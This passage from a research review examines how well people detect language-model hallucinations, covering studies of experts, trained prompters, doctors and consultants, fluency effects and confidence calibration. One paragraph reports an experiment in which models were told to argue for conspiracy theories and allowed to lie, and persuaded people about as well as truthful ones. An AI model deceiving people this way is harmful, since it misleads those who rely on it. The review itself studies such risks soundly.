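Peh and colleagues have designed a test that measures checking separately from other skills. It marks the finished work, assesses the candidate's own understanding with the AI switched off, and uses signal detection theory to analyse checking tasks. So far, they have supported the design with about 700 simulated runs and trials of the grading, in which only one of 155 candidates who simply copied the AI's answer reached the pass mark. These results do not show whether people who prompt well also check well.

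Riedl and Weidmann (2026), whose work Peh and colleagues summarise, applied a similar statistical model to people. They separated a person's ability when working alone from their ability when working with AI, and found the second to be a distinct trait. This would mean that people who do well alone are not always the strongest with AI. But ability with AI includes choosing what to ask, writing the prompt, judging the answer and correcting it, so a single score does not separate skill at prompting from skill at spotting errors. Peh and colleagues add that researchers have not screened tasks of this kind for how well the AI does alone, so some scores may mostly reflect the AI's performance.

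### How much subject knowledge helps

People who have studied a subject can be quite good at spotting a model's mistakes in it. Deutsch and Oca showed 38 engineering students four solutions by GPT-5.1, two of which were wrong. The students had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or electromagnetism. They rejected 92% of the wrong solutions and 21% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a slight lean towards rejection. They did far better than the French pupils, although the tasks were very different. The study had no comparison group without the coursework, so it cannot show how much of the students' performance came from knowing the subject.

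In the same study, students who were more frequent AI users judged the solutions less accurately (ρ = −0.364, p = 0.025). Those who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations also tended to do worse, but the correlation was weaker (ρ = −0.301, p = 0.066). Frequent use is not the same as prompting skill, and with 38 people and a top score of four, a handful of mistakes could produce these correlations. Still, they don't support the idea that experience with a model teaches people to spot its errors.

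In *MEDHALU*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues compared how well experts and lay people judge health answers. They collected 2,077 health questions with answers by medical experts and had GPT-3.5 write new answers, most of them with a deliberate error. Thirty people with a degree in medicine or health and thirty without one then judged a sample of 500 answers. The table gives their scores and GPT-4's as macro-F1, which averages performance on the true and the false answers. A perfect judge scores 1, and someone who calls every answer false scores about 0.43.

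| Source of the questions | Experts | Lay people | GPT-4 | GPT-4 given an expert's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health articles (HealthQA) | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Real questions from the public (LiveQA) | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Questions about medicines (MedicationQA) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The experts did better on all three sets but still made many mistakes, particularly on the longer, messier questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, where they judged 59% of the answers correctly. About 71% of the answers in that set contained a planted error, so if the sample had the same mix, someone who called every answer false would have judged more of them correctly.

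The last column is also informative, although GPT-4 is now an old model. GPT-4's instructions already told it to look for three kinds of error and quote the faulty passages, but it did better when the prompt also included an expert's reasoning about the answer. This fits the view that it had lacked medical knowledge rather than clear instructions. However, an expert's reasoning may reveal the verdict, which would make the improvement less impressive.

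One reason to be careful with the main comparison is that some of the planted errors were not false statements. When asked what damage hydrogen peroxide would do to a broken eardrum, for example, GPT-3.5 warned that it can cause damage, which is unhelpful but true. Agarwal and colleagues also report very high agreement between the experts and the intended labels (a kappa of 0.83), which is hard to reconcile with 59% accuracy on one of the sets.

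The experts told the researchers that they had decided by combining what they already knew with searches of trusted sources such as UpToDate, BMJ Best Practice and the NHS website. Their advantage may have come from knowing more medicine, checking more often or knowing where to look. This supports the view that spotting errors depends on subject knowledge and checking, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

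*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023) reports that students could judge the scientific quality of ChatGPT's answers when they had enough prior knowledge. Students with less knowledge found it much harder to tell a complete answer from one that contained no mistake but missed the key point.

One result seems to contradict this. The French pupils who felt more confident beforehand that they knew the topic were worse at judging ChatGPT's answers (β = −0.35, p = 0.042). Abdelghani and colleagues conclude that subject knowledge did not protect them, but the study measured the pupils' confidence without testing their knowledge. If people rate their knowledge of science as inaccurately as they rate their AI literacy, the result shows that feeling knowledgeable can be a handicap, and actual knowledge could still help.

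Students' own accounts are harder to interpret. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students for examples of hallucinations they had seen. Most of the subjects they named were in or near their own field, such as programming, mathematics and electrical engineering. That might be because they notice more errors in subjects they know, or equally because they ask about those subjects most. About a quarter of the comments about subject matter concerned general information or unfamiliar topics, so students sometimes catch errors outside their field. Students cannot report the errors they missed, so their accounts cannot settle whether knowing a subject helps them spot errors in it.

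### How people notice errors and how often they check

Many users first suspect a hallucination because something looks wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. About two thirds of the users said they had come across hallucinations. Of these, 58% said they had recognised them by the poor quality of the content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. Another 14% of the 187 users could not tell whether they had ever received a hallucination.

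Shoufan and Esmaeil found much the same among their students. Of 96 comments on how to identify hallucinations, a little over half described signs in the answer itself, such as illogical statements, padding or missing sources. The remaining 46% described some form of checking, but nearly a third of those relied on the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Fewer than a third of all the comments mentioned comparing the answer with something else, such as lecture notes, a book or the output of running the code.

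Signs in the text work well for spotting answers that contradict themselves, but they do not help with a well-written answer that gives a wrong date. True answers can also be long-winded, so some of the students' signs may make them more suspicious without making them more accurate.

People also say they check quite often. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The survey probably overstates how much users in general check. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and some participants who said they always verify also admitted to accepting summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys that found less checking. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its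 accuracy. In one by the consultancy EY, fewer than one in three users said they checked regularly.

How people choose what to check may matter more than how often they check. A quarter of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they decide by what is at stake. They look up a claim for a university essay but not one they are merely curious about. This is sensible when time is limited, because it puts the effort where an error would do most harm. Others go by how the answer looks. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me."

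That second rule has a serious flaw, because a user who checks only odd-looking answers will rarely check the most convincing falsehoods. In the formula above, v is the share of unrecognised false answers that the user checks, so v will be low for these falsehoods. The user might check half of everything they read and still miss most of the errors that matter. Subject knowledge helps here too, because it makes more false answers look odd. Another participant described a better rule, which was to check more when the stakes are high, when the answer seems illogical and when they know too little to judge it themselves.

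### Why experts still miss fabrications

Subject knowledge is not enough to stop experts from passing on invented facts in their own field. Lawyers have done so repeatedly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in the federal court in Manhattan, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing judicial decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who did the research had practised for about thirty years. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

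Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about such filings. It records failures by lawyers and by people who represent themselves. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many people used AI to prepare a filing and removed the invented cases before anyone else saw them.

The legal example shows that subject knowledge can help users catch errors that break a rule they know, but helps little with errors in arbitrary facts. A physics student who understands forces can work out that a solution is wrong, but a lawyer cannot work out from legal principles that a particular decision does not exist. Nobody remembers every case, and an invented one can have a plausible name, court and date. Case citations are arbitrary facts, like the birthdays that Kalai and colleagues discuss. For errors like these, k is close to zero even for an expert,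 and spotting them depends almost entirely on whether the expert looks the case up.

Experts also have to think to check. In a *Current Opinion in Psychology* review announced by the economic consultancy Analysis Group (2026), Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey distinguish three things that earlier researchers often conflated: scepticism, which is recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking; verification, which is using another source to check it; and reliance. A lawyer can be sceptical of chatbots in general and still skip verification the night before a deadline.

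This distinction also affects how far we can trust the results on expertise. Agarwal and colleagues told their experts to look for hallucinations, and Deutsch and Oca asked their students whether each solution was correct. Both groups had a reason to suspect errors that people rarely have when they are trying to finish a piece of work, so they probably did better than they would have in their everyday work.

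Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists, even without legal training. A trainee who searches for the case will catch a fabrication that a senior partner misses by trusting the brief. Legal knowledge becomes useful when the case exists but does not support the claim, because the reader then has to understand the decision.

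## The case that prompting skill encourages over-trust

Good prompts usually get good answers, so a person who prompts well sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them. The answers are also complete, well organised and in the format the user asked for. After enough of these, the user may stop checking and accept a false answer. The work of writing the prompt may also increase the user's trust, because people can be slow to doubt a result they helped to produce.

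If this is right, prompting skill mainly changes response bias. Skilled users would accept answers more readily in general, so c would rise, while d′ may stay the same. They would then do better when the model is right and worse when it is wrong. A good test of over-trust therefore needs both kinds of task, and the best-known experiment on the subject had both.

### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

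*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment on working with AI, in which 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, took part. Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of prompt engineering. The overview's videos and documents explained and illustrated effective ways to use the model.

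About half of the consultants (385) invented a shoe for a neglected market and worked through 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to drafting a press release. The team checked beforehand that GPT-4 did this sort of work well from simple prompts.

The other 373 worked on a business case the team had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without much human guidance. They had to tell the chief executive of a fictional company which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what the figures meant. If a consultant gave GPT-4 only the instructions and the files, it reached the wrong conclusion. The error resembled an intrinsic hallucination, since a user could catch it by checking the answer against the files.

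The consultants had good reason to do well, because the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus, and the firm commended the top 20% to their supervisors.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business case: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Business case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Business case: coherence, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
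| Shoe tasks: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |

On the business case, both groups with GPT-4 did clearly worse than the group without it. In the overview group, 50 of 125 consultants recommended the wrong brand, compared with 20 of 129 who worked unaided. Yet graders who did not know the right answer rated the AI-assisted reports as more coherent, and even among the wrong reports the difference was about 1.4 to 1.8 points. A manager who judged the reports by how well they argued would have had trouble identifying the wrong ones.

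On the shoe tasks, the overview improved quality slightly more than GPT-4 alone did (p between 0.01 and 0.05, depending on the analysis). When experts in shoe design graded the same work, the improvement was again small and borderline significant. The overview group therefore did a little better where the model was strong and worse where it was weak, as would be expected if the overview had made people more willing to accept the model's answers.

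### How much the prompting overview explains

The experiment gives strong evidence that access to GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on the business case, but much weaker evidence that the overview reduced accuracy further. The group given the overview scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the group given GPT-4 alone, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. If the overview had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eleven. The published counts imply a 95% interval from about 1 point in the overview group's favour to about 22 points against it.

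There was also only one such case, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge. The overview may have suited that case badly, and there is no way to tell from a single case.

The model is also old. The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and the researchers point out that a new release can make a model capable of any given task. A current model might well read the interview notes correctly and name the right brand, in which case a consultant who trusted it would do well. The experiment is still evidence of how people treat a wrong answer, but that may have changed too. ChatGPT had been public for only a few months when the consultants took part, so few of them can have had much practice with it.

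Attending an overview is also different from being skilled at prompting. The experiment's results do not include a score for the consultants' prompts, so they cannot show whether the overview improved them. Before the experiment, the consultants rated their familiarity with prompt engineering. When the researchers controlled for this rating and six others, the gap between the groups hardly changed. That makes it less likely that the overview group happened to contain more experienced prompters, but it doesn't show whether experienced prompters made more mistakes.

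Even if the overview did cause extra errors, over-trust is only one possible reason. The overview might have taught people to hand more of the case to GPT-4, or to write prompts that drew out a more persuasive version of the wrong recommendation. In the second case, the consultants would have been no more gullible, but the error would have been harder to spot. BCG's platform recorded every prompt and response, so researchers could in principle count how often each group received the wrong recommendation and how often it then accepted it. The reported scores cover only the final recommendations, so they don't separate these two rates.

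### AI literacy and overestimated scores

Another argument that prompting skill encourages over-trust draws on how people judge their own work. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2025, since published in *Computers in Human Behavior*), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people in the United States to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the entrance exam for American law schools. Each problem appeared beside a GPT-4o chat window, and participants had to send at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right.

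Participants answered 12.98 problems correctly on average but estimated that they had answered 16.50 correctly, overestimating their scores by about three and a half points. They did better than an earlier sample of 3,543 people, who averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI, but slightly worse than GPT-4o alone, which averaged 13.65.

A second study with 452 people offered a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group without AI:

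| | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

Both groups in the second study overestimated their scores by nearly four points, so it gives no sign that using AI made people worse at judging them. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes the gap between actual and estimated scores as widening with AI. The first study's results fit that description, but its comparison group came from someone else's experiment. The second study is better evidence because it recruited both groups in the same way and gave them the same incentive.

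AI did change who overestimated their own performance. Without AI, weak performers usually overrate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates a general tendency to overestimate from weak performers' extra uncertainty about their own ability. They found clear evidence of this extra uncertainty in people who worked without AI but detected none in those who used it. They suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how well they were doing.

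The finding most relevant to over-trust is that participants with AI who claimed more technical understanding of it overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Both correlations are small, accounting for about 4% of the variation. They come from a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire, which also asked participants about their ability to appraise AI critically and apply it in practice. Practical application is probably the closest of the three to prompting skill, but its correlations with overestimation, 0.05 and 0.09, did not differ reliably from zero.

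The questionnaire also records how AI-literate people think they are. Verí's review found almost no relationship between such ratings and scores on tests of AI knowledge. People who overrate their technical understanding may also overrate their exam performance, in which case the result has little to do with AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in self-reports.

Misjudging one's own score is different from missing a hallucination. Suppose that GPT-4o gets 6 of the 20 problems wrong. One user corrects 4 of its errors, scores 18 and guesses 20. Another corrects none, scores 14 and guesses 14. The second user guessed their score exactly but missed every error. Overconfidence can even make people distrust AI. Koch cites an experiment with 249 people, by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have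 taken.

The confidence ratings come closer to measuring detection. Fernandes and colleagues used them to calculate how likely a participant was to feel surer of a right answer than of a wrong one, where 50% would be chance. The average was 62% with GPT-4o in both studies and 61% without AI, so people had only a faint sense of which answers were wrong, with or without AI. In the second study, this sense was weaker among people who claimed more technical understanding (r = −0.21) or more practical ability (r = −0.15). These two correlations are the study's best evidence that feeling skilled goes with missing errors. But in the first study, the corresponding correlations were −0.10 and 0.05, both compatible with zero.

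The participants did little that would count as skilled prompting. In the first study they sent 11,944 prompts, and about three quarters of these repeated all or part of the problem, which they could copy with a button on the screen. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described pasting in the questions and trusting the answers. This is good evidence that people accept a model's answers uncritically when the task makes it easy, but the people who did so were mostly not writing careful prompts.

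### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. This training should have made them less prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it oneself. One might expect training in prompting to work best for people who, like these doctors, also know the subject.

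Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could use their normal reference sources and consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 doctors and planted clinically significant errors in three of the six for the other 22. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, for their final choice and for the next steps they proposed. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

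| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −26.6 to −10.0) |

The 14-point average drop understates the effect of the planted errors, because it includes three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the drop in the cases with errors was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably greater still.

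The trial shows that bad advice still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training harmed them, because every doctor in both groups had taken it. To find out, researchers would need to give the same flawed recommendations to untrained doctors and compare the two drops. The figures above are compatible with untrained doctors losing 30 points, which would mean the training halved the damage, or losing only 5, which would mean it made doctors more vulnerable.

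An abstract for a talk on this research, KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), says that AI training brings behavioural risks as well as benefits. This trial cannot establish such risks, though it does show that the doctors still needed protection. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of warnings with the newer ChatGPT-5.1, cannot establish them either, because all 72 of its doctors had also had AI training.

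The trial provides even less evidence about prompting. The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, so a doctor's skill at writing prompts could do little to improve them. The training also combined prompting, which may have made the tool more attractive to the doctors, with critical evaluation, which may have made them more wary of it.

The study also had no group without ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the doctors who received flawed advice did worse than they would have on their own, as the BCG consultants did, or only missed the help that the other group received.

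### Why skilled users might trust too much

The simplest explanation for the BCG result is that the consultants who had seen the overview hurried, which left them less time to find the telling detail in an interview. They finished the business case about five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone, and the statistical evidence for this difference is stronger than for the difference in correct answers.

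But the time spent may be a result of trust rather than its cause, since someone who already believes the answer has no reason to keep reading. If the overview did make people hurry, it did so only in some kinds of work. On the shoe tasks, the overview group took about 65 minutes to reach the last question and the group with GPT-4 alone took about 61, a difference small enough to be chance.

Other evidence links over-reliance to skipped reading rather than to good prompting. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 77 people took a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a language model that the researchers had supplied with plausible falsehoods. The people who relied on it most tended to skip reading the task, paste in whole paragraphs and accept false statements even after hesitating over them. Those who relied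 on it least read the task carefully and worked through the material in detail. The over-reliers' habits are poor prompting, since users must read a task before they can specify exactly what it requires.

Satisfaction with the result may matter more than haste. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index found that users gave more direction and did less checking when Claude produced a document or code. Lee and colleagues, whose survey Koch summarises, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 people in office and professional jobs. People who trusted the AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported putting in more. This would predict more checking if prompting skill makes people confident in themselves, but less if it makes them confident in the tool. The survey did not measure prompting skill, and people are not always good at reporting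 how hard they thought.

Users may also become more confident when the model expresses confidence. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence that an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was removed, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. Something similar may have happened in the law-school study, the first study of Fernandes and colleagues. Before they started, participants expected GPT-4o to solve an average of 16.5 of the 20 problems by itself. Afterwards they estimated 17.7, although its real average was 13.65. The average estimates are rough, because the replies varied so widely that some people must have given numbers above 20. But on average, participants do not seem to have thought less of the model after the 20 problems, even though it typically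 got nearly a third of them wrong.

The two studies give fair support to the idea that users take on a tool's confidence, but they don't link this effect to prompting skill. Neither compared novices with expert prompters, and a novice who cannot judge an answer might take on more confidence than an expert would. The case would be stronger if studies showed that people who write better prompts also take on more of the model's confidence when it is wrong.

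The third possibility is that familiarity alone encourages over-trust. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had just used AI on a task chose it more often for the next one than people who had not, and became worse at judging how much time it saved. People who chose AI for the easy tasks took about seven seconds longer than those who worked alone, and reported more effort. Working alone first did not make people any less likely to use AI later. Familiarity can therefore lead people to rely on AI more than the time it saves justifies. However, people who misjudge how much time AI saves can still notice when its answers are false.

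Studies of frequent users give weaker support to this case, partly because frequent use is not the same as prompting skill. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) cites a survey by Lepp and Kaimre of 231 computer science students, in which those who used chatbots more often for programming performed worse. Deutsch and Oca found that engineering students who used AI more often were worse at judging its solutions. Both results are correlations, and weaker students may turn to chatbots more because they need more help.

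After Bashardoust and colleagues ran a prompting workshop for Swiss journalists, the journalists rated ChatGPT slightly less helpful than before, though the change was not significant. This result does not support the over-trust view. If trust in a model reliably increased as people learned to prompt, we would expect the ratings to rise at least slightly.

### Whether moderate users are the best calibrated

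A more specific version of the over-trust view holds that familiarity with AI helps up to a point and then does harm. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Novices tend to reject AI, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very experienced "power users" may rely on it too much. If this is right, courses should aim for moderate AI literacy, and the best prompters may be among those who trust AI too much.

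The upside-down U must describe calibration, not trust. Trust would keep rising with familiarity, from too little among novices to too much among power users, and calibration would peak where trust matches what the system can do. That point depends on the system, so no single level of familiarity can be right for every model. If a model improves and its users' trust stays the same, power users who used to over-trust it become well calibrated.

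The evidence for the curve is thin. Haritz and colleagues support it with one paper, a statistical model of public trust in AI by Alruwaili and colleagues (2025), and write only that power users "may" over-rely. Measuring how much people trust AI cannot, on its own, establish whether their trust is calibrated. Haritz and colleagues' own proposal is a method for teaching machine learning in schools, and they describe its link to calibrated trust as theoretical and so far untested.

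They suggest that power users over-rely on AI because they have used it a lot without learning how it works or fails. If so, technical understanding should protect people. But in the law-school study, people who rated their own technical understanding higher tended to overestimate more. Both could be true if those people understood less than they believed, but someone would have to test their knowledge to find out.

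Haritz and colleagues also review research that counts against the idea that knowing more about AI leads to over-trust. In an experiment by Chiang and Yin, people who had received a lesson in machine learning relied on a model when it performed well and held back when its output was doubtful or flawed. Another study found that people with more general digital literacy trusted medical AI more, while those with more AI literacy trusted it less. Neither result is about prompting, and people who trust AI less don't necessarily detect more of its errors, but together the results make it hard to argue that knowing about AI always makes people more likely to accept its output.

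*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which found a curve with a different shape. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries made decisions with the help of AI in a national security setting. People with the least knowledge of AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

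The two accounts match on novices but differ on experienced users. They may be describing different people, since heavy use of a chatbot and knowledge of how it works don't always go together. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also didn't use language models or write prompts. A skilled prompter could be near the top of either scale, or could have plenty of experience and little technical knowledge, which would be risky on both accounts.

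## Why fluent answers are believed

Many participants in the law-school study believed a chatbot's mistakes without having written careful prompts, so the answers themselves must be part of the explanation. They are usually easy to read, fairly long, friendly and confident. These qualities tend to occur together, but researchers have varied some of them separately, and they don't all affect readers in the same way.

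### Why easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. People use this ease as a clue to truth, often without noticing. Statements that they have met before, or that are easy to read, feel familiar and therefore more likely to be true. When repetition causes this, psychologists call it the truth effect. Ease of reading also changes what people think of a writer. In a 2006 paper on needlessly long words, Daniel Oppenheimer found that readers judged authors less intelligent when their text was more convoluted.

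Trusting clear, detailed writing is reasonable when the writer is human. Someone who writes a clear, detailed page about kidney disease has usually studied it, because such a page is hard to write without knowing the subject. A person who is bluffing tends to be vague or confused. But pretraining teaches language models to write well whether or not they have the facts, so their fluency isn't good evidence that an answer is correct.

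As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the statements on some subject are true, and that human writers express 80% of the true ones clearly but only 40% of the false ones. Clear writing is then twice as common among true statements, which raises the odds that a clear statement is true from 9 to 1 (90%) to 18 to 1 (about 95%). If a model instead writes 95% of both kinds clearly, a clear statement from it is still only 90% likely to be true, and a reader who trusts it more because it is clear is making a mistake.

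In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. In *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, Vidotto (2026) writes that readers may feel a model is deliberately deceiving them. Vidotto attributes this impression to several causes that require no intention to deceive, including the truth effect and training that rewards plausible wording.

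Precise details can mislead just as clear prose can. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not measured memory, and the figure appeared nowhere in it. Illingworth noticed only because he had written the paper, and he remarks that a number like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked". A human author who gives an exact percentage has usually measured something or looked it up, but a model can produce one as easily as any other word.

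People also seem to find false arguments from a model about as persuasive as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. They found no consistent advantage for the truth across several leading models. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy.

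The false arguments in these experiments were deliberate lies in a debate, and a model trying to persuade may be more convincing than one that gets a date wrong. Arguments against a conspiracy produced more of the large changes in belief than arguments for one, and later corrections undid the effect of the false arguments. Still, the experiments suggest that people cannot count on a model's false arguments sounding weaker than its true ones.

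### How style can change sensitivity or bias

If good writing removes the same amount of doubt from every answer, the reader will flag fewer answers, both true and false. Response bias (c) rises, but sensitivity (d′) stays the same, because false answers still raise more doubt than true ones by the same margin as before. One would expect this from a model that always writes equally well.

Style can also vary from one answer to the next. If it varies without any relation to the truth, it makes some false answers look better and some true ones look worse, and the reader's judgement becomes noisier. Let s be the standard deviation of the doubt that style adds or removes, measured against the spread of the reader's doubt without it. With normal curves, sensitivity becomes

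d′ / √(1 + s²)

If s is 0.75, a reader with a d′ of 1.0 drops to 0.8. A style that followed the truth would have the opposite effect. For example, a model's errors would be easier to find if it sounded hesitant mainly when it was wrong.

So the same quality can shift users' bias with one chatbot, reduce their sensitivity with another and improve it with a third. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to show people both true and false answers in each style. Some of the best-known experiments used only, or almost only, false answers.

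### Fluent language and the Radboud experiment

In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination* (2026), communication scientists at Radboud University used a two-by-two design to vary whether a chatbot was fluent or curt and whether its answers were accurate or contained hallucinations. The readers had all passed a quiz on the subject, *The Lord of the Rings*, but most of them missed the errors. According to the university's research page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated the fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers.

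If the two ratings were equal, fluent language made up for the hallucinations. Suppose errors lowered the curt chatbot's rating by one point. The fluent chatbot also made errors, so its fluent language must have raised its rating by about one point.

However, readers may rate a chatbot highly because they like how it writes and still doubt a particular answer. Missing most of the errors means a low hit rate, but d′, which measures how well readers tell true answers from false ones, also depends on the false-alarm rate, or how often they flag true answers as false. The result fits a shift in bias, with fluent writing raising people's opinion of whatever the chatbot wrote. It isn't evidence that fluency made readers worse at telling true answers from false ones.

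The quiz makes the missed errors more surprising, but perhaps only slightly. Tolkien's books are full of names, dates and family trees, which are arbitrary facts like case citations. A reader can pass a general quiz without knowing the particular fact that a chatbot gets wrong.

### Why longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. They used multiple-choice exam questions with GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2, and short trivia questions with a small version of GPT-4o.

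The researchers measured the models' confidence using probabilities that chatbots don't normally show. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model gave to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The table shows how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

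| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | Participants' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Under the usual assumptions about normal distributions, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and between 0.3 and 0.4 for the participants. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to participants. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at judging answers about it, although, as with AI literacy, such ratings may be a poor measure of what people know.

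Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but this may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers had picked questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, and the three models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A participant who was used to a chatbot doing better on everyday questions would have looked overconfident here, even if they had a fair idea of its usual accuracy. The choice of questions affects the measure of overconfidence much more than the scores in the table, which depend on how people ranked the answers.

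A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations by length and by level of confidence, with three lengths and three levels ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). The long explanations by GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the level of confidence.

In this experiment, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test favoured no difference between the two by about four to one.

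Processing fluency explains this result poorly, since reading 115 words takes more effort than reading nine. Readers may instead take length, like clear prose, as a sign of knowledge or care. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that participants read shallowly and relied on simple cues. They also suggest that models may write long answers because developers train them partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

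The result matters for prompting because users can ask for more detail at any time, and a fuller explanation may make them more confident in an answer without making them better able to judge it. However, most of the participants lacked expertise in the exam subjects, and the researchers told those who saw the trivia questions not to look anything up. A long explanation could impress them, but they had little means of checking it. The engineering students in Deutsch and Oca's study judged full worked solutions far better. A worked solution gives a reader who knows some mechanics individual steps to check.

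### When confident wording helps and when it misleads

People's confidence depended strongly on how certain the model's wording was. With all three models, people were least confident when the answer included a statement of uncertainty and most confident when it included a statement of certainty.

Steyvers and colleagues balanced these phrases across the questions regardless of whether the answers were right, so "I am sure" could appear with a wrong answer and "I am not sure" with a right one. Such wording should act as noise and reduce sensitivity. The scores of 0.54 and 0.57 are lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 that participants reached with ordinary explanations, which is the direction the formula above predicts. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments used different people and different explanations.

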